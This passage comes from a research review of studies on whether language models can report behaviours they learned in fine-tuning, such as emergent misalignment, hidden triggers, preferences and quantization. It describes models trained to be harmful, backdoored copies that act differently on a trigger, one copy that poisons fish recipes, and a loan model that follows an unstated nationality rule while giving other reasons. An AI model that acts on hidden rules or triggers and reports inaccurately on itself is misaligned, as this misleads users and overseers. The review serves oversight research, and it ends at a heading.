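The most complete before-and-after test is in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of each size of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Both kinds of data can make a model broadly harmful, which is called emergent misalignment. They then realigned each copy by training it on correct trivia answers or secure code.

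The behaviour test consisted of 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. Each model answered every prompt ten times. GPT-4.1 graded the answers for harm, and only the most harmful answer to each prompt counted.

The researchers measured self-description by asking the models to rate themselves on six scales, such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest. They asked in four ways: a choice between two words, a number from 0 to 10, agreement with a statement, and an indirect test. In the indirect test, they might tell a model that harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, then use its choice of language as the rating. A separate test gave the models hypothetical choices, such as whether to avoid harm or accept it to reach a goal. All scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful. The table gives averages over the three model sizes.

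| Training data and measure | Original | Misaligned | Realigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: harmfulness of answers | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: self-rated harmfulness | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Trivia: harmful intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Code: harmfulness of answers | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: self-rated harmfulness | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Code: harmful intentions | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

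On average, self-ratings rose when behaviour got worse and fell when it improved. The trivia models' self-ratings followed much the same pattern, averaging 0.67 across all six scales when the models were misaligned and 0.15 after realignment.

Some of the rise could be noise. A model that chose its words at random would average 0.5, and ambiguous answers in the word and language tests also counted as 0.5. Vaugrante and colleagues mention that the code models often gave random or irrelevant outputs, so a model that answered partly at random could reach 0.36 without any knowledge of its behaviour. But randomness can't explain the trivia models' 0.92 for harmful intentions, or their self-rating of 0.79 on the scale from helpful to unhelpful.

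Across the 15 models (three original, six misaligned and six realigned), harmfulness and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, partly because the original models scored near zero on both. Correlations calculated from the published averages are about 0.8 among the misaligned models but only about 0.4 among the realigned ones. These figures are rough, with six models in each group, but they suggest that self-ratings were a poorer guide to harmfulness after realignment.

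### Repaired models that rated themselves too well

The figures for the trivia models by size show where the problem lies.

| GPT-4.1 size | Harmfulness: original, misaligned, realigned | Self-rated harmfulness: original, misaligned, realigned |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.07, 0.80, 0.18 | 0.00, 0.64, 0.00 |
| Mini | 0.08, 0.60, 0.52 | 0.00, 0.59, 0.26 |
| Nano | 0.07, 0.73, 0.60 | 0.06, 0.63, 0.17 |

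The full model mostly recovered and described itself as recovered. Mini and nano barely improved, yet their self-ratings fell substantially. The change score from misaligned to realigned is about 1 for the full model, 4 for mini and 3.5 for nano. A developer who relied on nano's self-rating of 0.17 would have thought the repair had largely worked.

These change scores need care, because the two scales measure different things. Harmfulness is the worst of ten answers, while the self-rating is an average. Suppose that each answer a model gives to a certain prompt has a 50% chance of being harmful. Ten answers will then include at least one harmful one 99.9% of the time. If realignment lowers the chance for each answer to 20%, ten answers will still include a harmful one 89% of the time:

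1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The typical answer improved by 30 points, but the worst-of-ten measure fell by only 11. A model that accurately described its typical behaviour would seem far too optimistic when judged by the worst of ten answers. Mini and nano may therefore have been less wrong than they appear. Vaugrante and colleagues have all ten answers to each prompt, so they could make a fairer comparison by averaging them.

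Another comparison depends less on the choice of scale. Misaligned mini and realigned nano both scored 0.60 for harmfulness, but mini rated itself at 0.59 and nano at 0.17. The difference in size could explain some of this gap, but the stage of training seems a more likely cause. One untested possibility is that earlier training had reinforced the original self-description so strongly that a few hundred correct answers could restore it before they had corrected the behaviour.

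When Vaugrante and colleagues realigned the mini model trained on insecure code, its harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.32, but its self-rated harmfulness rose slightly, from 0.24 to 0.31. They recommend using self-reports alongside tests of behaviour and do not consider them sufficient for oversight.

### Self-monitoring or a change of character

Misaligned models may describe themselves accurately without reviewing their own conduct, as an actor playing a villain can. The actor threatens people and, if another character asks, may admit to being wicked, because both the threats and the admission are part of the role.

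*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) summarises one such theory, the persona selection model. According to this theory, a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one, the helpful assistant. Insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model towards that character. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that such a shift, without any introspection, may explain why their models described themselves as misaligned.

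*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that such characters affect behaviour. The researchers, at OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into a very large number of components, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for components that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, and found one that represented a "toxic persona". Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed such answers. Some misaligned models also mentioned a "bad boy" persona, or one called AntiGPT, in their written reasoning.

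*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Adding a single component produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The paper also reports that harmful fine-tuning suppressed components connected with the model's identity as an assistant, which could plausibly change its answers about itself.

These experiments show that persona components influence a model's behaviour, but not that a single persona governs both its behaviour and its self-description. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested the second claim directly in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained copies of an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of flawed data, then showed each copy descriptions of a clearly aligned and a clearly misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

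The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet the legal and security models were among the most harmful. The legal model gave at least one harmful answer out of ten on 92% of prompts, and the security model did so on 97%, compared with 87% to 93% for the three models that chose the misaligned description. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply.

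After harmful training, three of the six models still chose the aligned description. If the training had simply given the models a villainous persona, all six should have described themselves as villains. The three rated their misalignment between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model, so training had partly changed their self-descriptions, but not enough to alter their choice between two systems.

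Self-monitoring doesn't explain the results well either. Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own earlier answers beside an invented answer of the opposite kind, and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but at or below chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless, but only 14% when it was very harmful. A model that recognised its own answers would have picked them in both cases. These models seem instead to have picked whichever answer suited the character they described, even when they had written the other one.

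In preliminary work on model activations, Weckauff and colleagues found one direction that separated harmful from harmless answers and another that separated bad self-ratings from good ones. The two were almost at right angles in every model, so moving along one would hardly change the position on the other. Probes for harmful behaviour did not reliably predict self-ratings. These results also fit the idea that training can change a model's behaviour while leaving its self-description largely unchanged.

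Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to the idea of a general evil persona for a different reason. They took 822 prompts and measured how close each was to the harmful training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models were harmful mainly on prompts close to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. When the researchers instead instructed models to act evil, the models were harmful whether or not a prompt resembled the data, and the average correlation was only −0.08.

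Fine-tuning may change a model's self-description only if questions about the model's character are similar enough to the training data. That could explain the insecure-code model, since programming tasks look nothing like questions about values. It doesn't readily explain the legal and security models, which were trained on bad advice much as the financial and medical models were. Weckauff and colleagues don't know which property of the data makes the difference.

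Harmful training can also distort how a model uses a rating scale. Costa and Vicente asked GPT-4o to answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. Originally, 19% of its ratings were at the extremes of the scale. The figure rose to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% even after training on secure code. Its answers to repeated questions also became less consistent. Self-rating studies therefore need check questions like those in the VATA-ADL, with answers unrelated to harm. Otherwise a general drift towards extreme answers could be mistaken for a change in self-knowledge.

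A change of moral character does not explain every result. GPT-4o's predictions partly followed its changed answers even on whether the second letter of the next country would be "o" or "h", which a villain persona does not determine. Such a persona also would not lead a model to name "ring" as the word it wants the user to say. The persona account is most convincing for broad moral self-ratings, which a model could infer from the character alone.

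The distinction between narrow and broad questions may also reconcile two results on insecure code that seem to conflict. Bozoukov and colleagues' model usually described its code as insecure, while Weckauff and colleagues' model described itself as an aligned system. The comparison is loose because the models were different versions of Qwen with different training. But the two answers are compatible, since a model might report the habit it learned from its examples without reporting the wider harmfulness that came with it. The patient TD similarly knew of his paralysis but not its consequences.

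### Changing the self-description to change the behaviour

If a model's self-report is only derived from its behaviour, changing the report should not change the behaviour, but if one persona produces both, changing either might change the other. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 and two open models in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*.

In the first test, most misaligned models gave scattered answers when asked "Who are you?" 100 times, and often failed to name their real developer. The models also lost the ability to tell their own summaries of news articles from another model's. In all but one case, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

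Tagade and colleagues then trained models on 2,000 examples of this recognition task. One of these models was a GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and music. Recognition training reduced its average misalignment from 0.49 to near the original 0.03. Training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge worked about as well, with all four results between 0.05 and 0.08.

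Recognition training did better as protection. When GPT-4.1 received the extra training before the harmful data, all four kinds lowered average misalignment, but only recognition training lowered it on all four tests, which covered truthfulness, open-ended questions, sabotage of oversight and framing a colleague. In the open models, other kinds of protective training sometimes increased misalignment, but recognition training never increased it substantially.

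The researchers also trained models on the same recognition task with the correct answers assigned at random, so that the models learned to confuse their own writing with another's. This training increased misalignment in both open models, whether it came before or after training on the harmful data. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions, so the researchers have no measurements for those.

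Tagade and colleagues see this as evidence that a disrupted identity contributes to misalignment. A simpler explanation is that random labels are wrong half the time, and wrong answers to trivia questions can cause misalignment by themselves. Training a model with random labels on a task unrelated to identity, such as choosing the longer of two summaries, would help test whether confusion about identity matters.

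In another experiment, researchers trained the original GPT-4.1 only on a misaligned version's answers to questions about its own nature. The newly trained model became slightly more misaligned overall than the one that had written the answers. Training on the original GPT-4.1's self-descriptions had no similar effect. This is the best evidence that self-description can influence conduct, since the training data consisted of statements about the self. It isn't conclusive, because a model can also pick up traits from another model's text through statistical traces unrelated to its meaning. Having a third model paraphrase the statements would remove many of those traces.

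Weckauff and colleagues found a weaker link between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour. They trained models to claim consciousness and then trained them on harmful advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but behaved hardly any differently. Training on the consciousness claims after the harmful advice reduced both harmful answers and how misaligned the models rated themselves. But training models to deny consciousness reduced harmful answers about as much, so the particular self-description may not have mattered. The claims and the denials both presented the model as an AI system reflecting on its nature, which could have strengthened the ordinary assistant character.

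How well the interventions worked also depended on how the harmful training had affected the model's identity. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 was misaligned but still usually answered "Who are you?" correctly. Tagade and colleagues found that recognition training and similar methods worked less well on this model than on the one that gave scattered answers to the question.

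## Experiments in which the description came late or not at all

A model trained to take risks will often describe itself as risk-seeking. Other fine-tuned models do not report the behaviour they have learned, or begin to report it only long after learning it. Researchers have varied the training method, the layers that training can change and the conditions that trigger the behaviour to find out which of these determines whether a model reports it.

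### The forbidden ingredients

Agarwal's recipe model left out garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar, but could hardly name any of the ingredients it avoided. Agarwal trained a second version with rewards. It wrote eight recipes for each of 300 dishes, and a program scored each recipe by the share of the five ingredients it left out. Agarwal expected this version to report its habit better because it had to discover what earned the reward, whereas the first version only imitated finished recipes.

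The test put four questions to each model about 100 new dishes:

- what the model would use
- what a professional chef would use in a traditional version
- what the model would use, and then what a chef would use that the model would avoid
- which common ingredients the model would not use, given that it had "been trained to avoid certain ingredients"

| Result | Untrained | Trained on examples | Trained with rewards | Two-part reward |
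|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own ingredient lists without any of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% | 3% |
| Dishes where it gave a chef at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% | 91% |
| Ingredients named as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Named at least one when told about the training | 65% | 19% | 19% | 65% |

Reward training produced the same avoidance and even worse reports. The untrained model used at least one of the five ingredients in 96% of its lists, so it had no general avoidance to report. Yet it named a forbidden ingredient in 65% of its answers to the last question, so a model can evidently score well on these questions by guessing. The fall from 0.48 therefore does not show that the model lost knowledge of itself.

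Five out of five wasn't realistic either, because the third question asks about ingredients a chef would use in that particular dish, and few dishes contain both soy sauce and heavy cream. Still, the untrained model listed at least one of the five among the chef's ingredients in 93% of dishes, so a model that accurately described its own habit should have averaged about one or more.

When asked about chefs, the trained models also mostly stopped mentioning the five ingredients, whereas a model that had lost only its self-knowledge would still mention them. Agarwal concludes that training suppressed the words in every context, and a model that can hardly produce the word "garlic" cannot name garlic as something it avoids. This would also explain why training with rewards did more damage than training on edited recipes. The recipes were full of ordinary cooking knowledge for the model to imitate,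 while the reward depended only on the absence of five words. The comparison is provisional, because it comes from one small model and the two versions trained on different numbers of dishes.

Agarwal tried two remedies. The first added 20 questions and answers to the 900 recipes, each answer naming all five ingredients. The model still named an average of 0.16 of the five as avoided, though its score on the last question rose from 19% to 43%. The second remedy, the two-part reward in the table, rewarded the model for leaving the ingredients out of its own cooking and for including them in a chef's. Whenever one reward rose during training, the other fell. The model ended up using the ingredients almost everywhere, even though it achieved the best score for naming them as avoided.

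One of Agarwal's results seems to show that self-knowledge survived training, but the recipes used in the test can hardly have come from a successfully trained model. When asked what it would personally use, a model predicted whether each ingredient would appear in its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a rule based only on how often each ingredient appeared. These recipes left out garlic only 19% of the time, whereas a successfully trained model omits all five ingredients, including garlic, in about 90% of dishes. Agarwal does not specify which model wrote the recipes.

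Even a correct figure would prove little, because answering "what would you use?" means producing an ingredient list, which is nearly the trained behaviour itself. The model could answer accurately out of habit, without representing that it has the habit. A better test would show it two lists labelled A and B, one with garlic and the other with asafoetida, the substitute from its training, and ask for the letter of the list it would be more likely to write. If the model chose correctly, it had represented the habit but couldn't report it because the necessary words were suppressed.

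### A loan officer that never mentioned its rule

A model may fail to report what it has learned even when training did not discourage it from using the relevant words. *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), a write-up of preliminary research, describes a model that often mentioned loan applicants' nationality but never gave it as a reason for its recommendations. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B to reason in writing about whether an applicant would repay a loan, then recommend approval or rejection. The main reward was for the correct recommendation, which was always to approve Canadians and reject Americans. The reward did not penalise any mention of nationality.

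The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. Its reasoning never included nationality as a factor. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, about as often as before training (42.8%), mostly in a summary of the applicant's details.

The reasons it did give changed with the applicant's nationality. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, a 65-year-old administrator spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model called this a minor concern when he was Canadian and cited a high risk of default when he was American.

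To test whether this reasoning affected the recommendation, the researchers took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality. They switched the nationality in each application, kept the original reasoning and had the model recommend again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model relied mostly on the written reasoning. A reader replied that the model might still have decided from the nationality first, then written reasoning to justify that decision and copied the answer from it. The two accounts are compatible, because in both a rule affects the recommendation through written reasons that do not state it.

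Rewards can strengthen only what a model already produces at least occasionally, so they could not teach the model to argue from nationality if it never did so. The chat model's earlier training may also have discouraged it from citing nationality. But the researchers repeated the experiment with more acceptable grounds, such as education, occupation and age, and the model seldom cited those as reasons either. How often it cited an attribute changed only modestly, tending to rise if citing it had correlated with correct answers before training and to fall if it had correlated with wrong ones. The exception was net income, which the model discussed all the time, though it called a small surplus worrying and a small deficit harmless.

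The researchers did not ask the model directly whether it favoured Canadians. If they had, it might have reported the bias at once.

### Reports that lagged behind choices

Plunkett and colleagues designed a task that asks directly and has a numerical answer. For Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, 100 characters each made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew a hidden weight between −100 and 100 at random for each one. A character picks the option with the higher score:

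score = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

Here p is the weight and x is the attribute's value, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. Suppose a character gives noise a weight of −100 and capacity a weight of 40, and two washing machines differ only in noise and capacity. A loud, large machine (noise 0.8, capacity 0.9) scores −80 + 36 = −44. A quieter, smaller one (noise 0.3, capacity 0.2) scores −30 + 8 = −22, so the character buys the quieter one.

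The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples showed which option the character preferred, but not the weights behind the choice. The models then made new choices, and the researchers used logistic regression to find the weights that best explained them. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute.

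The weights behind the models' choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The weights the models reported correlated with those behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. When the untrained models answered the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what buyers like cannot explain the result. Training the models to report correctly for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected, because learning to choose could also have given them a tendency to state the right weights without introspection.

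Atkinson and colleagues repeated the task with open models from the Qwen3 family, which allowed them to test a model at many points during training. They used two measures:

- decision performance, the correlation between the intended weights and the weights behind the model's choices
- faithfulness, the correlation between the weights behind the model's choices and the weights it reported

Faithfulness measures how closely the report matches the model's actual behaviour, so a model that has learned the wrong preferences can still get a perfect score by reporting them accurately.

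| Qwen3 32B | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Between the two checkpoints, the model's reports improved greatly while its choices improved a little, although no training example contained a request for a report. Anyone who tested it only at checkpoint 1000 would have concluded that it could not describe its preferences.

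Before this training, all the Qwen3 models except the smallest reported their preferences better than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training replaced the common-sense preferences with random ones, and faithfulness fell. It began to recover only in the 32B model.

The drop seems to be partly due to an outdated self-description, with the model choosing by its new preferences and reporting its old ones. One could check this by comparing the reports at checkpoint 1000 with the choices the model made before training. This can't explain the whole drop, because the 4B and 8B models ended up with clearly negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended towards the reverse of their preferences. The new weights were random, so reports based on common sense should have had a correlation of about zero with them. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm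 explanation for the negative values.

The early drop also did not appear when the 32B model reasoned in writing before it reported. This was a single training run, but it suggests that the model could already work out its preferences at checkpoint 1000 if it reasoned first. It might, for instance, have imagined a few purchases and inferred the weights from what it would buy. That would be more like a patient learning from a video of himself than like directly reading an internal state.

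Atkinson and colleagues did not see this delay when they trained two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on the same task, in 15 configurations. Faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low. Reports became highly faithful only in the larger, 31B model, so size seems to matter in both Gemma 4 and Qwen3, while the delay may be specific to Qwen3.

### How early in the network the change is stored

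A model runs through its layers in order, so during one pass a late layer's result cannot reach an earlier layer. Atkinson and colleagues propose that a model can report a preference only if training has stored it in an early enough layer for the existing reporting machinery to use. This would also explain why written reasoning helps, since each word the model writes goes back in at the first layer.

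They first tested the idea by switching off the adapter one layer after another, starting from either the first layer or the last, and watching where the preferences disappeared from the model's choices and reports. The preferences disappeared five to six layers earlier at checkpoint 3000 than at checkpoint 1000. They had apparently moved towards the start of the network by the time the reports became accurate. However, longer training could have caused both changes independently.

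A second experiment limited which layers could learn the preferences. Qwen3 14B has 40 layers, and it reported its preferences poorly when the adapter covered all of them. Atkinson and colleagues trained new adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest. These models still chose well, with decision performance of at least 0.75, and their reports were much more accurate.

An adapter in fewer layers also has fewer weights, which might have helped by itself. So the researchers froze the early layers instead. Faithfulness was about zero when they froze the first 20 or more layers, and negative when they froze the first 5, 10 or 15. The position of the trained layers made the difference, not their number. Even with only the first five frozen, when training could still have used layers 10 to 20, the reports were no better.

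Atkinson and colleagues checked their similarity scores for choosing and reporting by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to restore the same share of the effect. This is better evidence than a similarity score because the researchers changed the model and observed the result.

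The proposal resembles the disconnection theory of anosognosia, except that training put the preference where the model had no link, rather than severing an existing one. Atkinson and colleagues do not know why further training moves preferences to earlier layers.

Two studies of simple adapters fit the idea that a model describes a learned behaviour better when the change is stored in its earlier layers. In the first, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to predict the outputs of a function with a meaningless code name, such as 3x + 2, and then asked it to describe the function. Adapters in all layers gave almost no correct descriptions, while an adapter in a single early or early-middle layer gave many. Wang and colleagues suggest that the single-layer adapter does better because it is less prone to overfitting,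 or learning the examples too specifically. But adapters in single late layers also did badly, which we would expect if storage depth matters but not if overfitting is the cause, unless the late adapters had failed to learn the function at all.

In Bozoukov and colleagues' experiments with the smallest possible adapters, the best layers for self-description were layer 19 for risk-taking, layer 6 for insecure code and layer 16 for the word game, all in the first half of their models. Because the best layer differed so much between behaviours, there is probably no single depth at which a change becomes reportable.

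### Behaviour tied to a trigger

Wang and colleagues also compared what a single-layer adapter adds to the activations when the model reads a training example and when it reads an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions pointed along almost the same line in both cases, so the adapter was in effect adding a fixed vector whatever the text was about.

The words most closely associated with this push in a model that had learned to choose safe options included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Kannada words for "reducing" or "less", as well as "clarinet". Such a push would explain why Bozoukov and colleagues' tiny adapters changed both behaviour and self-description.

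A model that behaves differently only after a particular phrase may have nothing to report when a question doesn't contain that phrase. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when a trigger was present and to play it safe otherwise. It followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples, but when they asked whether it had such a trigger, it did worse than the original model.

Surprisingly, a single fixed vector could also produce this conditional behaviour. Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the vector changes what the model attends to in the preceding text, so that the trigger, when present, pushes the model towards risk. Such a model has learned to respond to a phrase, but it may have no separate representation of the fact that it does.

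That account is plausible but is based on one task. Betley and colleagues had better results with the same kind of trigger, so the failure is not inevitable. Every method Wang and colleagues tried failed to produce reports, so they had no successful case for comparison.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) changed seven copies of Qwen3 14B so that each behaved differently under certain conditions. One copy replied in French when the prompt contained a particular marker. Another put poisonous ingredients in fish recipes but not in other recipes, and it also came to give dangerous advice when a prompt mentioned the sea. The researchers then asked each copy 100 general questions about itself, such as whether anything was unusual about how it responds, and collected five answers to each question.

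Most of the copies rarely described their hidden behaviour. For the three whose behaviour had spread beyond the training examples, none of the 500 answers was correct. One of the three had learned to give false answers to trivia questions, much like the GPT-4.1 models that rated themselves as harmful. The trigger may explain the difference, since this copy lied more generally only under certain instructions. But the GPT-4.1 models were also asked about specific traits, while the Qwen copy had to name the trait unprompted. Asking both models both kinds of question, with and without the trigger, would separate the two explanations.

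A behaviour can leave a trace in a model that does not report it. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained an extra adapter to draw out reports, and tested it on the French-speaking model at five stages of training. They scored the behaviour by how much more French the model produced with the marker than without it. At the first two stages, with scores of 0 and 0.26, the model reported the behaviour correctly on at most 8% of the questions. From the third stage on, with scores of 0.70 or more, it did so on over half. With the adapter, the reports appeared as soon as the model had properly learned the behaviour, without the long lag of the unaided Qwen3 32B. However, the researchers trained a new adapter at each stage, so the result concerns what someone can extract from the model, not what the model reports by itself.

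A model might also be able to report that it has a trigger but not what the trigger is. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) therefore uses a stricter test, in which the model has to name the trigger when the prompt does not contain it. It would also be informative to test whether a model can describe its behaviour only while the trigger is in the conversation. Such a model would resemble the patients who recognise their paralysis only when they try to move.

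### What models can detect in their own activations

A fine-tuned adapter may often amount to a fixed push on the activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) used a method called concept injection to test whether a model can notice such a push. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

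Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The released models never falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In the successful trials, Opus 4.1 reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

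To test whether an injection made the model more likely to answer yes to any question, Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions to which the right answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought only to have an excuse to talk about bread. When it was offered the chance to talk about any concept even if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%.

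Success depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the injection. Models with only pretraining did no better than chance even with the full explanation, so the ability seems to depend on later training.

Noticing a disturbance is also different from identifying it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises evidence that the two rely on separate mechanisms, and that models often detect an anomaly but invent its content. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) takes the same position. In one of its controls, a second model reads the conversation and judges whether the first received an injection. If the second model did as well as the first, the first would not need access to its own activations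 to answer.

Some models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the experiment with an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, injecting the concept only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation. It checked the probabilities of possible answers for signs of detection, as well as the answers themselves, because the probability of "yes" can rise slightly even when the model still answers "no". Measuring these probabilities when asking a fine-tuned model about its behaviour could reveal partial knowledge that a count of correct answers would miss.

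In another of Lindsey's experiments, models compared what they had written with what they had been about to write. Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced word, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The comparator theories describe something similar in patients whose intention to make a movement leads them to feel that they have made it. This kind of detection worked best when the concept was injected just over halfway through the network, which is not the best layer for noticing injected thoughts, so a model that can notice an injected thought may still be poor at recognising its own output.

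None of these experiments shows that a model can detect fine-tuning. An injected concept stands out because the model's weights and its normal processing of the question are unchanged. A fine-tuned adapter is present in every conversation, so its effects are part of the model's normal processing. One could test whether this matters by switching an adapter on halfway through a conversation. If the model detected the switch, but not an adapter that had been on from the start, it would be detecting a departure from its recent activations without having any information about how it used to behave.

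## Compressed models that cannot report their own state

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. It is useful for testing self-reports because researchers know exactly what they changed, can choose how severe the change is, and still have the original model. Like an adapter that has been on from the start, quantization gives the model no contrast with its earlier state. Izawa and colleagues compressed four open models and asked them about the compression.

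### How rounding damages a model

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. In the version that Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, describe, the weights are in groups of 64, and each group has its own step size:

step = largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign ÷ (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

Here b is the number of bits. Each weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Suppose the largest weight is 0.7. With 4 bits the step is 0.7 ÷ 7 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. With 8 bits the step is about 0.0055, and they become roughly 0.342 and 0.039. In the small model Qwen3 0.6B, 4-bit rounding set 15.8% of the weights to zero, compared with 0.9% for 8-bit rounding.

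Izawa and colleagues used this method along with GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to limit the damage from compression. They made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, and compared them with the 16-bit originals.

### What the models reported

The researchers asked each version whether anything inside it had been modified, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 forms, which varied the wording and the order of the options. The models had to answer without reasoning in writing first.

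Even the original models could not reliably report their own state, so only a difference between versions could count as evidence of awareness. The 8-bit versions answered much as the originals did. At 4 bits, Qwen3 8B reported quantization more often, but Llama and Qwen3 32B hardly changed, and the results varied greatly between compression methods. Izawa and colleagues attribute the shifts to poorer performance rather than awareness. If a model that usually said "no" starts answering more randomly because of damage, it will say "yes" more often even if it cannot detect the damage.

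They also tried a counterpart to the video replays that helped some stroke patients. Before asking the questions, they showed each version one of its own answers to an ordinary question. This did not consistently help. A video of a paralysed arm clearly shows the deficit, but a single answer from a compressed model may contain no mistakes.

### A trace inside the model but hardly any in its text

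The classifier that tried to identify a model's version from its writing had only slight success, mostly with the 4-bit texts. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For Gemma, the classifier recognised 47.6% of the 4-bit texts, 36.7% of the 16-bit texts and 29.8% of the 8-bit texts.

In the activation test, all three versions read the same prompts. The classifier did no better than chance at the embedding layer, which the researchers had left uncompressed. It was nearly perfect in the compressed layers until the last third of the network, where its accuracy fell but stayed above 80%. The classifier did as well with only the direction of the activations as with the full activations, but reached at most about 60% accuracy with only their overall size. Compression therefore shifts the activations in a characteristic direction.

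That does not show that the model uses the signal. The classifier learned from 6,300 labelled examples, and with that many it can find differences that do not affect the model's answers. One could test this by adding the 4-bit pattern to the original model's activations and checking whether its reports change, but Izawa and colleagues leave such steering to future work.

### Learning to recognise compressed text

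Izawa and colleagues next trained the original models to identify which version had written a text.

| Task | Chance | After training, across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Name the version that wrote a single text | 33% | 35–39% |
| Pick which of two texts came from a given version | 50% | 58–64% |
| Pick which of three texts came from a given version | 33% | 61–63% |

With three texts side by side, the models identified the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time but scored below 50% on the other two. A model that recognised 4-bit text 85% of the time and guessed at random between the other two versions would average (85 + 50 + 50) ÷ 3 ≈ 62%, so the 4-bit texts explain nearly all of the improvement. The models learned to tell when one text was worse than another, but not to judge a text on its own.

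The reader in these tests was always the uncompressed model, so the tests did not show whether a compressed model can recognise changes in its own behaviour. It would be useful to know whether a 4-bit model could learn the same comparison from its own answers and the original model's.

An earlier study, *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization* (Poon and Xu, 2025), reported that many models could accurately detect their own compression, especially when given reference examples. Izawa and colleagues object that the examples leaked the labels and that the study had no chance-level baseline. If the labels did leak, the models could have copied the answer from the prompt.

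### An adapter that reads the trace

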